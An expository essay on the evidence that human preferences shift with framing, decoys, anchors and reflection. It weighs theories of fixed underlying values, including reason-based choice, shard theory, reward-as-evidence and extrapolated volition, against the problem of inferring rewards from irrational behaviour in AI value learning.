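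Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to the perspectives from which we see objects. One mountain may look taller than another from one valley and shorter from the next. The comparison suggests that people whose preferences change with the frame are making a mistake, since the mountains have heights a surveyor could measure. But someone who knows that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent has no similar way to check which option they prefer. They may still feel drawn to the certain option when they think of the people saved, and to the gamble when they think of the deaths.

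### Adding an inferior option

Huber and colleagues added an option to a choice without changing the original options. In one of their problems, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while a second costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Some people will prefer the cheaper beer and others the better one. The researchers added a third beer, a decoy, which also costs $1.80 but has a rating of only 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the decoy, because the first beer is better and costs the same. But the decoy still has an advantage over the second beer, because it costs less.

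In most models of choice, a new option cannot make people more likely to choose an old one. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, a new option reduces the others' shares by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two original beers stays the same. Huber and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 153 students, covering cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one raised the share of the option it resembled, the target, by about 9 percentage points on average, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Researchers call this the attraction effect.

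A decoy might work by changing how large a difference looks. The two original beers are 20 quality points apart, which is the whole range on offer. A decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, so the same 20-point advantage may seem smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should work even better. But decoys that widened the range a little and those that widened it a lot both raised the target's share by about 13 points, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The students might also have compared the options in pairs and counted how often each one won, which would favour the target because it always beats the decoy.

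The effect was much weaker within individuals. Ninety-three of the students answered again two weeks later, with the decoys removed. The target's share fell from 56% with a decoy to 53% without one. Excluding the few cases in which students had picked the decoy, they changed their answer in 109 of 541 cases. In 69 of these, they switched from the target to its rival after the decoy was removed, but in the other 40 they switched from the rival to the target. Much of the change therefore had nothing to do with the decoy. Huber and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because some students repeated their first answers.

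The attraction effect, one of the best-known findings in consumer research, now looks narrow in scope. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that nearly all demonstrations described every attribute with a number. They ran 38 studies and found no significant attraction effect in the 27 that let people experience at least one attribute directly or see it in a picture. When they added a watered-down grape drink to a choice between cherry and grape drinks, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, although a drop of that size could have been due to chance.

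The most informative of these studies kept the options the same and changed only how they were displayed. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the riskier bet from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second study with 791 people and smaller prizes had similar results.

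Frederick and colleagues also failed to repeat several well-known demonstrations. In one, adding a print-only magazine subscription for the same price as a combined print and web subscription had raised the share choosing the combined one from 43% to 72% among 59 business students. Frederick and colleagues found no effect among 515 people at a picnic. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in 2014 that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce this kind of effect had succeeded.

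These results weaken the case that inferior options regularly change what people prefer, but choices in the experiments still depended on context. Without any decoy, 14% of people chose the riskier bet when they saw the probabilities as numbers, and 24% did when they saw them on a wheel. In the second study, the shares were 21% and 34%. The bets were identical, so the format seems to have affected people's choices about as much as the decoy did. Some people may have misjudged the wheel's shaded areas, in which case their choices are better described as mistakes.

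### Arbitrary anchors and orderly answers

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported experiments in 2003 in which people's answers were arbitrary in one way and orderly in another. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and said whether they would pay that much for each product. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy it.

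Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16, even though the digits carry no information about a keyboard. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The first number raises or lowers all of a person's prices, and the person then keeps later prices in a sensible relation to earlier ones.

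They found the same pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. Before naming their price, some participants considered whether they would listen for 10 cents and others whether they would listen for 50 cents. The first group then asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer. An observer who saw only one group would have found a normal supply curve, with no sign that its height depended on an arbitrary question.

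Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and reported in 2014 that the anchor had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. They also calculated how persuasive a surprising first result should be. Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true effects and wrongly find an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses, they will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so only 64% of the positive results will be correct. If another team then repeats those 125 experiments with the same accuracy, about 97% of the hypotheses that pass again will be true, as will about 27% of those that fail.

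One failure therefore leaves real doubt about the original result without refuting it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides's 2021 review of many such experiments found that anchors had a moderate effect on prices overall, though the effect varied a good deal between studies. Arbitrary numbers can probably influence what people will pay, but the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to how much. Even in the original experiment, the anchors changed how people valued the products against cash but hardly affected how they ranked the products against each other.

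### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic concluded from decades of such research that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of recalling ones they already have. Kanwal and Tran further conclude that asking people what they prefer already intervenes in how their preferences form. In 1990, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated three views of preferences with an old joke about baseball umpires. The first umpire says he calls the pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that people have preferences and report them with some error. The second says he calls them as they are, which represents the view that people report their preferences exactly. The third says they are nothing until he calls them, which represents the view that there is often no preference until somebody asks for one. Tversky and Thaler thought the third view was closest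 to the evidence on reversals.

People who construct their preferences as they answer still do so systematically. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which way their students' answers would reverse because the students used regular methods, which the researchers suggested might even be sensible. Someone who adjusts a price roughly saves a lot of effort and usually loses little, unless someone has designed the bets to exploit the shortcut. A researcher who knew the method could predict the answers well. But the same method would produce different rankings for different questions, and it may not show which ranking the person would want an AI to act on.

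Plott, who had tried to discredit the reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people facing an unfamiliar task act impulsively or use crude rules. As they practise, get feedback and have reasons to take care, their choices come to reflect preferences they had from the start. On this view, experiments in which students answer each question once observe people when their choices reveal the least about their preferences. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their incomplete preferences can be resolved in exactly one way, and practice resolves them.

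Market experiments offer some support for Plott's prediction. In a 1996 study by Grether and James Cox, people priced bets by bidding in repeated auctions, and the usual reversals faded after several rounds in some types of auction. However, traders also see the prices that others set. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that people's bids tended to move towards the prices they had observed in earlier rounds, so practice can make people consistent by giving them a shared anchor.

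Practice could make people's choices consistent either by helping them discover a preference they already had or by constructing a new one. To tell which had happened, an experimenter would have to let similar people practise under different conditions. If Nadia's price for a bet ended up the same whether she had traded in an expensive market or a cheap one, she would probably have discovered something about what the bet was worth to her. If it ended up high after the expensive market and low after the cheap one, practice would have made her prices stable without revealing a preference she already had.

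### Evidence that choices are consistent

Psychologists have also claimed that people's preferences are intransitive. Tversky reported in 1969 that some people, choosing repeatedly between pairs of gambles, usually preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this pattern can occur without any intransitive preference.

Suppose Nadia chooses between three restaurants, and her ranking varies with her mood. On a third of days it is A, B, C, on a third it is B, C, A, and on a third it is C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive. But she prefers A to B on two days in three, B to C on two days in three, and C to A on two days in three. If an observer counts only what she usually prefers, her preferences form a circle. A better test uses the size of the proportions. If she has some transitive ranking every time she chooses, the probabilities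 have to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and the same must hold for every other order of the three. For Nadia, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she passes. Someone who went round the same circle 80% of the time would get 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 and fail. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and to a new experiment, and found that nearly everyone's choices were compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings.

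Allowing each person to have several rankings removes much of the evidence for circular preferences. But a value learner looking for one fixed ordering would still have to explain why Nadia's ranking changes from day to day, and decide which of her three rankings to act on.

In a study published in 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman measured how consistently more than 1,000 ordinary adults in the Netherlands made choices. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing money between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed every time. Suppose Nadia can have up to £20 in the first account or £10 in the second, or any mixture in between, and she takes £4 in the first and £8 in the second. She could have had £8 in the first and £4 in the second with a fifth of her budget left over, so she seems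 to prefer £4 and £8. If she then takes £8 and £4 when the limits are £10 and £20, she contradicts her earlier decision, because this time £4 and £8 would have left a fifth of her budget over.

The contradiction disappears if each budget is treated as a fifth smaller, so Nadia's consistency score is 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The average in the study was about 0.88, so most people's choices came fairly close to fitting a single ordering. Younger and better-educated people scored higher on average. People with higher scores also tended to have more wealth, even after Choi and colleagues accounted for income and education, which suggests the scores reflect something about how people make decisions outside the experiment.

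But participants made all 25 decisions in one session, on the same kind of screen, with the same wording. The people who priced the unpleasant noise were also consistent within their session, whichever anchor they had seen. The study shows that people can apply a stable standard across many prices, though it did not test whether they would have applied the same standard if the experimenters had described the accounts differently.

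### Weak preferences and firm ones

Most of these experiments used options that people had little reason to rank beforehand, such as trackballs, annoying noises and policies for an imaginary disease. Researchers also chose closely matched options, because a small influence can only change a choice that was already close. Huber, Payne and Puto accepted in a 2014 reply to their critics that they would not expect an attraction effect when people already have strong preferences between the options. After making a choice, people also tend to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, but Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

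The reversals between choosing and pricing are less likely to be limited to close calls. The paired bets had almost equal expected values, but the students greatly overpriced the long shots. With the same overpricing, a safe bet would have needed an expected value about $3.63 higher than the long shot's for their average prices to be equal. The bets were worth only about $2.50 on average. The students also said that their preferences were fairly strong, which suggests that people cannot always tell a firm preference from one that would reverse if they were asked a different question.

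No experiment here shows that rewording a choice could make people prefer a watered-down drink to a normal one, or pain to comfort, when everything else is equal. Nadia's preference for keeping her promise to Leo over breaking it for a penny is probably just as stable. An AI could learn a good deal from firm preferences like these, but they rule out only the worst options and leave most difficult comparisons unsettled.

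However, some preferences change with context even when the options are familiar. According to Kanwal and Tran, hunger and arousal reliably change how patient people are and how they judge risks, and this can affect choices that people have made hundreds of times. The runner who turns off the alarm on Saturday, for example, knows what both running and sleeping late are like.

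## Whether fixed values lie beneath changing choices

A runner who sets an alarm on Monday and turns it off on Saturday may still want the same thing on both days. A thermostat set to 20°C similarly turns the heating on when the room is cold and off once it has warmed up, while the setting stays the same. If people have fixed values that work like that setting, the experiments on framing, pricing and decoys show only that choices are a poor guide to them. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have looked for such values in the reasons behind choices, in the brain's reward signals, and in what people would conclude after long reflection. An AI that learns values needs them to rank the options as well as stay fixed, and values can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

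### Fixed reasons behind changing choices

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) argues that people compare options only by the properties they have in mind at the time, which it calls motivationally salient. Context affects which properties are salient, but the weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, stays fixed.

Their example is a choice of cakes. Suppose Nadia's fixed ranking puts "sweet and healthy" first, "healthy" second, "sweet" third and "neither" last. An oat cake is healthy but not sweet, and a chocolate cake is sweet but not healthy.

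| What Nadia has in mind | Oat cake counts as | Chocolate cake counts as | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | healthy | sweet | oat |
| Sweetness only | neither | sweet | chocolate |
| Health only | healthy | neither | oat |
| Neither | neither | neither | no preference |

In a bakery that smells of sugar, a customer may think only of sweetness and take the chocolate cake. After a medical check-up, she takes the oat cake. No single ordering of the two cakes fits both choices, but someone who knew her fixed ranking of cakes' qualities and which qualities she had in mind each time could predict them.

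This can happen without new information, since Nadia knows in the bakery that the chocolate cake is unhealthy. Dietrich and List give the case of a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. If only new information could change his preferences, he would have no reason to guard against his own later choice. Dietrich and List had already modelled such changes, which come from experiences or psychological shifts, in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009).

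A later version of the model also covers properties that depend on the menu. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes William, who is choosing from a bowl with two small apples and one big banana. Like Sen's dinner guest, he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. He ranks any polite choice above any rude one, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit, so he takes an apple. Then someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana. William's ranking of properties is the same both times, but the menu affects his choice in two ways. It determines which choices are polite, which is an influence he would defend, and the chocolate distracts him, which is an influence he probably would not.

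His choices alone do not show that he was distracted. He could also have every property in mind all the time and prefer greed to politeness when there is chocolate nearby. Dietrich and List accept that several explanations can fit the same choices, and suggest deciding between them using what people say, brain measurements and a preference for simpler explanations. They also warn that the model can explain any behaviour if "being this fruit in this bowl" counts as a property, much as an ordering of whole histories can. With tighter limits on properties, the model makes testable predictions. For example, if people never have more than three yes-or-no properties in mind, they can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels at a time.

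The model gives Nadia an ordering of cakes for each state of mind, so a value learner would still have to decide which state counts. An obvious candidate is the state in which she has every relevant property in mind, but she may never be in it. Dietrich and List allow that some properties may crowd out others, and cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States. The comparison suggested that people who think about payment may lose sight of the good their donation does.

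The fixed ranking of properties may not be an ordering either. Suppose that, of Nadia's three restaurants, A is cheap, B is quiet and C is close, and none has any other advantage. She can think about only two of these properties at a time, and she ranks cheap above quiet, quiet above close, and close above cheap. When she thinks about price and quiet, she ranks the restaurants A, B, C, because C is neither cheap nor quiet. Thinking about quiet and closeness gives B, C, A, and thinking about closeness and price gives C, A, B. Her fixed ranking of properties explains all three rankings of the restaurants, but it is circular, so there is no ordering beneath them. If she ever managed to think about all three properties at once, she would have to change how she ranks them to get an ordering.

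### Trade-offs made on the spot

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first judges the options by separate concepts, such as honesty and kindness. She then weighs these judgements against one another to rank the options, though some may remain unranked. Finally, she uses the ranking to choose an action.

Suppose a friend asks Nadia what she thought of his terrible concert. She could be blunt, which she scores 9 for honesty and 2 for kindness, or tactful, which she scores 8 and 6. She could also tell a flattering lie, which she scores 1 and 8. Normally she insists on an honesty score of at least 5 and then picks the kindest answer, so she is tactful. If her friend were dying, she might put kindness first and tell the lie. If she had no idea how to weigh the two values, she couldn't rank the three answers,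 because none scores higher than another on both honesty and kindness.

Nadia's judgements of honesty and kindness stay the same throughout. They are more complex than measurements of visible features. To judge whether an answer is helpful, for example, she has to work out what her friend is trying to do and whether the answer would help. An AI that learned these concepts could apply them to answers she had never considered, and could explain why she might like or dislike those answers. But it could not tell from the concepts alone how she ranks the answers, because she makes the trade-off between honesty and kindness on each occasion. The model therefore gives a partial ordering for each context, which may happen to be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't go through every stage each time, since they can store the results of earlier decisions as habits.

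In the weighing-relation model, by contrast, the trade-offs are fixed and only attention varies. An experimenter could compare the two accounts by making sure people had the same considerations in mind in two contexts. If people still traded honesty against kindness differently, a change in attention could not explain the difference, provided the contexts themselves were not among their considerations.

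Walasek and Brown (2023) also reject a universal scale of value. They propose that people can compare options only in terms of a "covering value", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. They point out that, without a universal scale, Arrow's impossibility theorem severely limits how rational an individual's decisions can be.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into an ordering while meeting three conditions: an option that every voter prefers to another must come above it, the order of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter may always get their way. In Nadia's case, the voters are her values. If each value gives her only a ranking, she can let one value always win, let a third option affect how she ranks the other two, or sometimes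 have no ordering. Letting a third option matter would make her open to decoys. Arrow's theorem does not apply if her values come in comparable amounts, so that she can say how much kindness makes up for a given loss of honesty. The concert scores do not show whether her values are comparable in this way, because a point of kindness need not be worth a point of honesty.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory explains how a person might develop many separate influences on their choices instead of one ranking. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. With repetition, the person develops a "friendship-shard", an influence that becomes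 active when the friend is nearby and makes another visit more likely. On this theory, people's values are collections of such shards, each tied to situations like those in which it formed.

The theory would predict the runner's change of mind. An influence formed over years of lying in a warm bed will be stronger at six on a Saturday morning than at a desk on Monday. Some shards can also work through plans. One that favours health might lead a person to avoid a sweet shop, so that the influence favouring sweets never becomes active.

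*Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research on learning and finds that it fits well with conditioning, in which animals and people come to associate particular cues and actions with rewards. But people also direct their attention deliberately, imitate others, learn from what others tell them, and can consciously connect experiences from very different situations. All this could make their values more coherent than a collection of shards. However, the essay argues that conscious plans don't always prevail, since people struggle to keep to diets.

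Shard theory describes a process and doesn't by itself provide a preference ordering. It explains why someone chooses to run on Monday and sleep on Saturday, but gives no reason to treat either choice as what the person really wants. *Broad picture of human values* tries to combine the theory with a utility function that stays the same across lifetimes and cultures and is related to human flourishing, though the essay calls its final picture speculative. Even if everyone does want to flourish, that aim is too vague to rank running above sleep until someone says what flourishing involves.

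### Reward as evidence about values

People often talk as though they could discover their own values, for example when someone finds after a promotion that status matters less to them than they thought. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, takes this talk seriously. It distinguishes learning, as an animal does when it adapts its behaviour, from learning about something, as a scientist does by revising an internal picture of the world. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people learn about their values in the scientist's way, with the reward signals in their brains as evidence.

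The person's picture of their values must then represent something. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives the example of a television showing a strange object that was generated by a computer program and exists nowhere else. Viewers can still notice a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later. The object is real to the extent that it is a compact way to describe what appears on the screen. In the same way, a person has values to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes their reward signals.

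To see how this standard could work, suppose Nadia enjoys 45 of the first 50 parties she goes to, but only 5 of the next 50. If we treat all 100 parties alike, even an efficient code needs 100 bits to record which ones she enjoyed. If we use one rate of enjoyment for the first 50 and another for the rest, the code needs only about 47 bits, plus about 7 to say when the change came and a few more for the extra rate. This description is much shorter, so her values seem to have changed. But suppose the first 50 parties were small and the others crowded. The rule that she usually enjoys small parties and dislikes crowded ones fits the record equally well without any change. Under this rule, her values stayed the same, and she learned something about them when the parties became crowded.

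Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to someone who thinks he values power but feels more squeamish than he expected when he has a chance to gain it by hurting others. If he would have felt that way at any earlier time, only his beliefs about his values have changed. They count it as a change in values when ageing or pregnancy alters a person's rewards for years. They compare a drug rush to a television whose screen goes half blue. Viewers assume the set is faulty because they know televisions often fail that way.

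On this account, a person whose reward signals fit one consistent valuation has a preference ordering, at least over the things the signals bear on. If different valuations fit different periods, the person has a series of orderings. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the signals may not compress into consistent valuations, and that a sceptic who denied there was anything to learn about would then be right. Their essay offers no measurements to settle the question.

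de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view from a puzzle about reinforcement learning. In the standard theory, reward both teaches the learner and is what the learner tries to obtain. One common learning rule compares what happened with what the learner expected:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the learner expects from situation s onwards, r is the reward it receives, and s′ is the next situation. Suppose a mouse that expects no reward hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. The error δ is 1, so the mouse raises its estimate for the sound from 0 to 1. The next time, the error is 0, so the estimate stays at 1.

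It is hard to find anything in people that could both guide their learning and define what is best for them. If reward consists of inborn responses to things like food and sex, then science and love are only ways of triggering those responses, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them directly. If reward consists of achieving goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem, then people must have learned those goals, and they would already have needed a target to learn them.

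de Font-Reaulx therefore separates the two jobs. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which is what the mind tries to obtain. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help us to judge how far away an object is but are not themselves the distance. Other evidence can also change the estimate. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. Basic value itself never changes.

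At least in simple settings, the usual learning rule will eventually find the basic value if the signals are right on average, but not if they are systematically biased. Suppose the basic value of a doughnut is 2, but its sugar produces signals that average 8. The estimate will settle at 8, and eating more doughnuts will not correct it.

In de Font-Reaulx's mathematical model, a hidden parameter gives every step a basic value, which would be enough to produce a complete ordering. But he does not claim that anything in the world makes people's estimates of basic value accurate. He imagines Kurt, who devotes his life to holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness does not exist. Similarly, a person might spend a lifetime trying to estimate basic value even if no estimate is correct. The theory could therefore be true of how people think even if there are no fixed values for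 an AI to learn.

New evidence about a person's values is also hard to distinguish from a change in those values. Suppose Nadia was bored by opera at 20 and loves it at 40. She may have discovered something that she valued all along, or her values may have changed. Wentworth and Lorell think that having children can change a person's values, while de Font-Reaulx would have to say that only the evidence changed. Asking whether Nadia would have enjoyed opera at 20 if she had known how to listen to it may not settle the question, because learning to listen might have taken years and changed her in other ways.

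One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay suggests that a child with hard-working friends may come to feel good about doing her duty, but would have felt good about solving puzzles if her parents had encouraged that instead. Looking back, she may not know which of these influences she endorses. Another commenter notes that some people who take a drug simply say they like it and do not think it has interfered with their rewards. Whether a reward signal counts as faulty therefore depends partly on how people see themselves.

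A third commenter cites the rats that come to like salt when they lack it, and suggests that the rats value a stable bodily state all along. Wentworth and Lorell's standard supports this interpretation if it gives the shortest description of the rats' rewards. But any change in values can be described as a fixed value with a condition, such as "opera, but only after 30". A long list of conditions would lengthen the description, though how much depends on the language we use to write it.

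Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the brain's estimates of reward don't capture all of a person's values, because values can also lie in how the person divides up the possibilities. For example, Nadia may never read a friend's diary because the idea doesn't occur to her, rather than because she expects little reward from it.

### What people would want after reflection

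In a 2004 essay on what he called coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would give him box B instead. Yudkowsky extended the idea to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

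Philosophers use the name "full-information theories" for similar theories of what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for Nadia is what a fully informed and rational Nadia would want the actual Nadia to want. For example, the fully informed Nadia might have no use for a map, but she would want the actual Nadia to have one.

These theories would provide a fixed ranking, whatever people now choose, if reflection always led a person to the same conclusions. But Shah accepted that her conclusions can depend on which arguments she hears. They may also depend on the order in which she hears them. Suppose Nadia is choosing between a research job in another city and a local job near her ageing father. She scores moving 9 for achievement and 3 for family, and staying 4 for achievement and 8 for family. At first, she gives the two values equal weight.

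She then hears a retired scientist describe the work she is proudest of and a man describe the last years he spent with his mother. A story moves Nadia only if it concerns a value she already gives at least 40% of the weight, and she then raises that weight by 20 percentage points. If the scientist speaks first, achievement rises to 70% and family falls to 30%, so the man's story no longer moves her. If the man speaks first, the reverse happens.

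| Who speaks first | Final weight on achievement | Score for moving | Score for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 70% | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| The man | 30% | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Nadia hears and remembers the same two stories either way, but their order determines whether she moves. Hearing them again in the same order would only push her further toward the same choice.

One could object that a rational person would not ignore the second story. If Nadia had to let every story affect her, the two would cancel out, and both options would score 6 in either order. But this rule gives her a tie, while her own way of reflecting gave her a preference, so someone has to choose between them. She might reasonably defend her own, since people cannot give equal attention to every story about every way of life.

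David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed objections of this kind in the 1990s. Sobel argued that comparing lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that knowing one can make it impossible to know another. For example, someone who has experienced many ways of life cannot also experience being Amish and knowing of no alternative. Even if she could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, she might judge them differently depending on which life she judged from. Rosati added that what a person comes to want can depend on the order and manner in which she learns the facts. Someone who could absorb all the facts might also be so unlike Nadia that it is unclear why that person's opinion should settle what is good for Nadia.

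Joe Carlsmith extended the objection in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. We could ask which one Nadia would endorse after reflection, but we would need to say what kind of reflection, and different kinds may give different answers. Carlsmith concludes that, unless the idealisations happen to converge, people have to choose which versions of themselves to trust. They can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as Fred did.

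But reflection can settle some comparisons even if it leaves others open. Suppose Nadia's father offers to move to the other city with her, an option that scores 9 for achievement and 8 for family. It comes first at all three sets of weights, scoring 8.7, 8.5 and 8.3. If we keep only the rankings on which every acceptable way of reflecting agrees, we get a partial ordering that puts this option at the top and leaves the other two unranked against each other. Yudkowsky allowed for such gaps, and used the word "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or depend on chance. The size of the gaps depends on which ways of reflecting count as acceptable, and nobody has a method for deciding that without relying on a judgement about values.

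### The dispute over an inner rational agent

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a broader criticism of economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological errors. They argued that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

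They imagined a person with ordinary human feelings but unlimited powers of reasoning. In a cafeteria, he may feel more like having cake when the cake is at the front of the display, and more like having fruit when the fruit is there. He has overlooked nothing and made no mistake. Better reasoning would not make his feelings the same in both cases, so there may be no underlying preference for the economists to recover.

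The same criticism applies, in different degrees, to the other attempts to find fixed values. Dietrich and List's model does not require an inner rational agent, but anyone who says that Nadia really wants whatever she prefers when she considers every property comes close to assuming one. Wentworth and Lorell do not simply assume that a consistent valuation exists, because they treat its existence as something that evidence could refute. The criticism applies most strongly to full-information theories, because they rely on the idea that more knowledge and better reasoning would produce a stable answer.

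The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in any agent of this kind. When Nadia misread the labels and picked the wrong light bulb, she chose badly by her own standards. Correcting the mistake gives us better evidence of what would be good for her. To do this, we need a way to recognise mistakes, but we do not need to suppose that she has a complete and consistent set of hidden preferences.

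Hausman is right about cases like the light bulbs, but his defence supports only as much of an ordering as correcting mistakes can produce. It does not help with the cafeteria, where there may be no mistake to correct, or with Nadia's two jobs. People can also disagree about what counts as a mistake.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem when the economist Maurice Allais showed him two pairs of gambles. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated an axiom of his own theory.

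To see why, imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Whichever option Savage takes, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second. In both pairs, the options differ only on tickets 1 to 11. One option pays $500,000 on each of these, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11. Under Savage's axiom, tickets with the same result either way should not affect the choice, so he should have favoured the same kind of option both times. When he set the gambles out like this, he reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error.

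Allais thought the original pattern of choices was reasonable because certainty has a value of its own. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for both positions, and most of those who had violated the axiom continued to do so. Savage's first answer was wrong by his own standard, but an AI that corrected everyone's choices by that standard would overrule people who had heard the argument for it and rejected it.

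## What a learner can recover from human choices

Savage could say which of his two choices he regarded as the mistake, but an AI that sees only a person's choices isn't told which ones the person regards as mistakes. Wang gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon from the start because it is cheaper. She may have had a gap in her preferences, because Lisbon is cheaper but Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture, and picked Lisbon arbitrarily. Or she may have started with a gap and deliberated until she preferred Lisbon. She makes the same booking in all three cases, but in the second and third she had no preference between the cities when she began to choose.

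A learner can fail to find a preference because the data do not identify it, or because it does not exist. Data identify a quantity if different values of it would have produced different data. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you cannot work out the first number, but it exists, and learning the second would tell you what it is. If Nadia had no view about the colour of her hall until she saw the paint samples, there is no earlier view for further information to reveal. More data of the same kind would not help in either case, so critics who say people have no fixed preferences to learn cannot rely on learners' failure to find them.

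### Separating what people want from how they plan

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known that several reward functions can explain the same actions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as when doubling every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Some of it disappears with more observation. A commuter who always takes the bus may like it because it is cheap or comfortable, and watching her after the fare rises could show which. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes an ambiguity that arises because people make mistakes, and that can remain however many situations an observer watches.

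They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π

An observer who knew the person's policy π perfectly could predict everything the person would do, but could not tell from π alone which reward function and planner produced it. For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into π.

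Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple agent, H, that can press two buttons, B0 and B1. An outsider can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B0 every turn and switches to its other button each time the outsider presses X. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth turn.

| What H might want | How often H got it | What pressing X might have done |
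|---|---|---|
| To press B0 | 4 turns in 10 | Overridden H's wishes, like coercive brain surgery |
| To press B1 | 6 turns in 10 | Released H from a constraint, like an annoying social obligation |
| To press B0 before X and B1 after it | 10 turns in 10 | Changed what gives H pleasure |

An AI built to help H should keep people away from X if H wants to press B0, and should press X at once if H wants to press B1. If H wants whatever it is currently doing, the AI has no reason to do either. We already know H's whole program, so watching it for longer cannot show which of these it wants. The same question arises with the runner who turns off her alarm on Saturday. Sleepiness may override her wish to run, the early hour may let her drop a plan she made to impress other people, or what she wants may change.

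Mindermann and Armstrong also construct three explanations that fit any behaviour whatever:

- A rational planner always takes the action with the highest reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- An indifferent planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, and the reward is always 0.

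According to these explanations, H never makes a mistake, makes one every turn, or wants nothing. If a learner could not rule out any reward function, it could not act safely, because whatever it did, under some reward function it would fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

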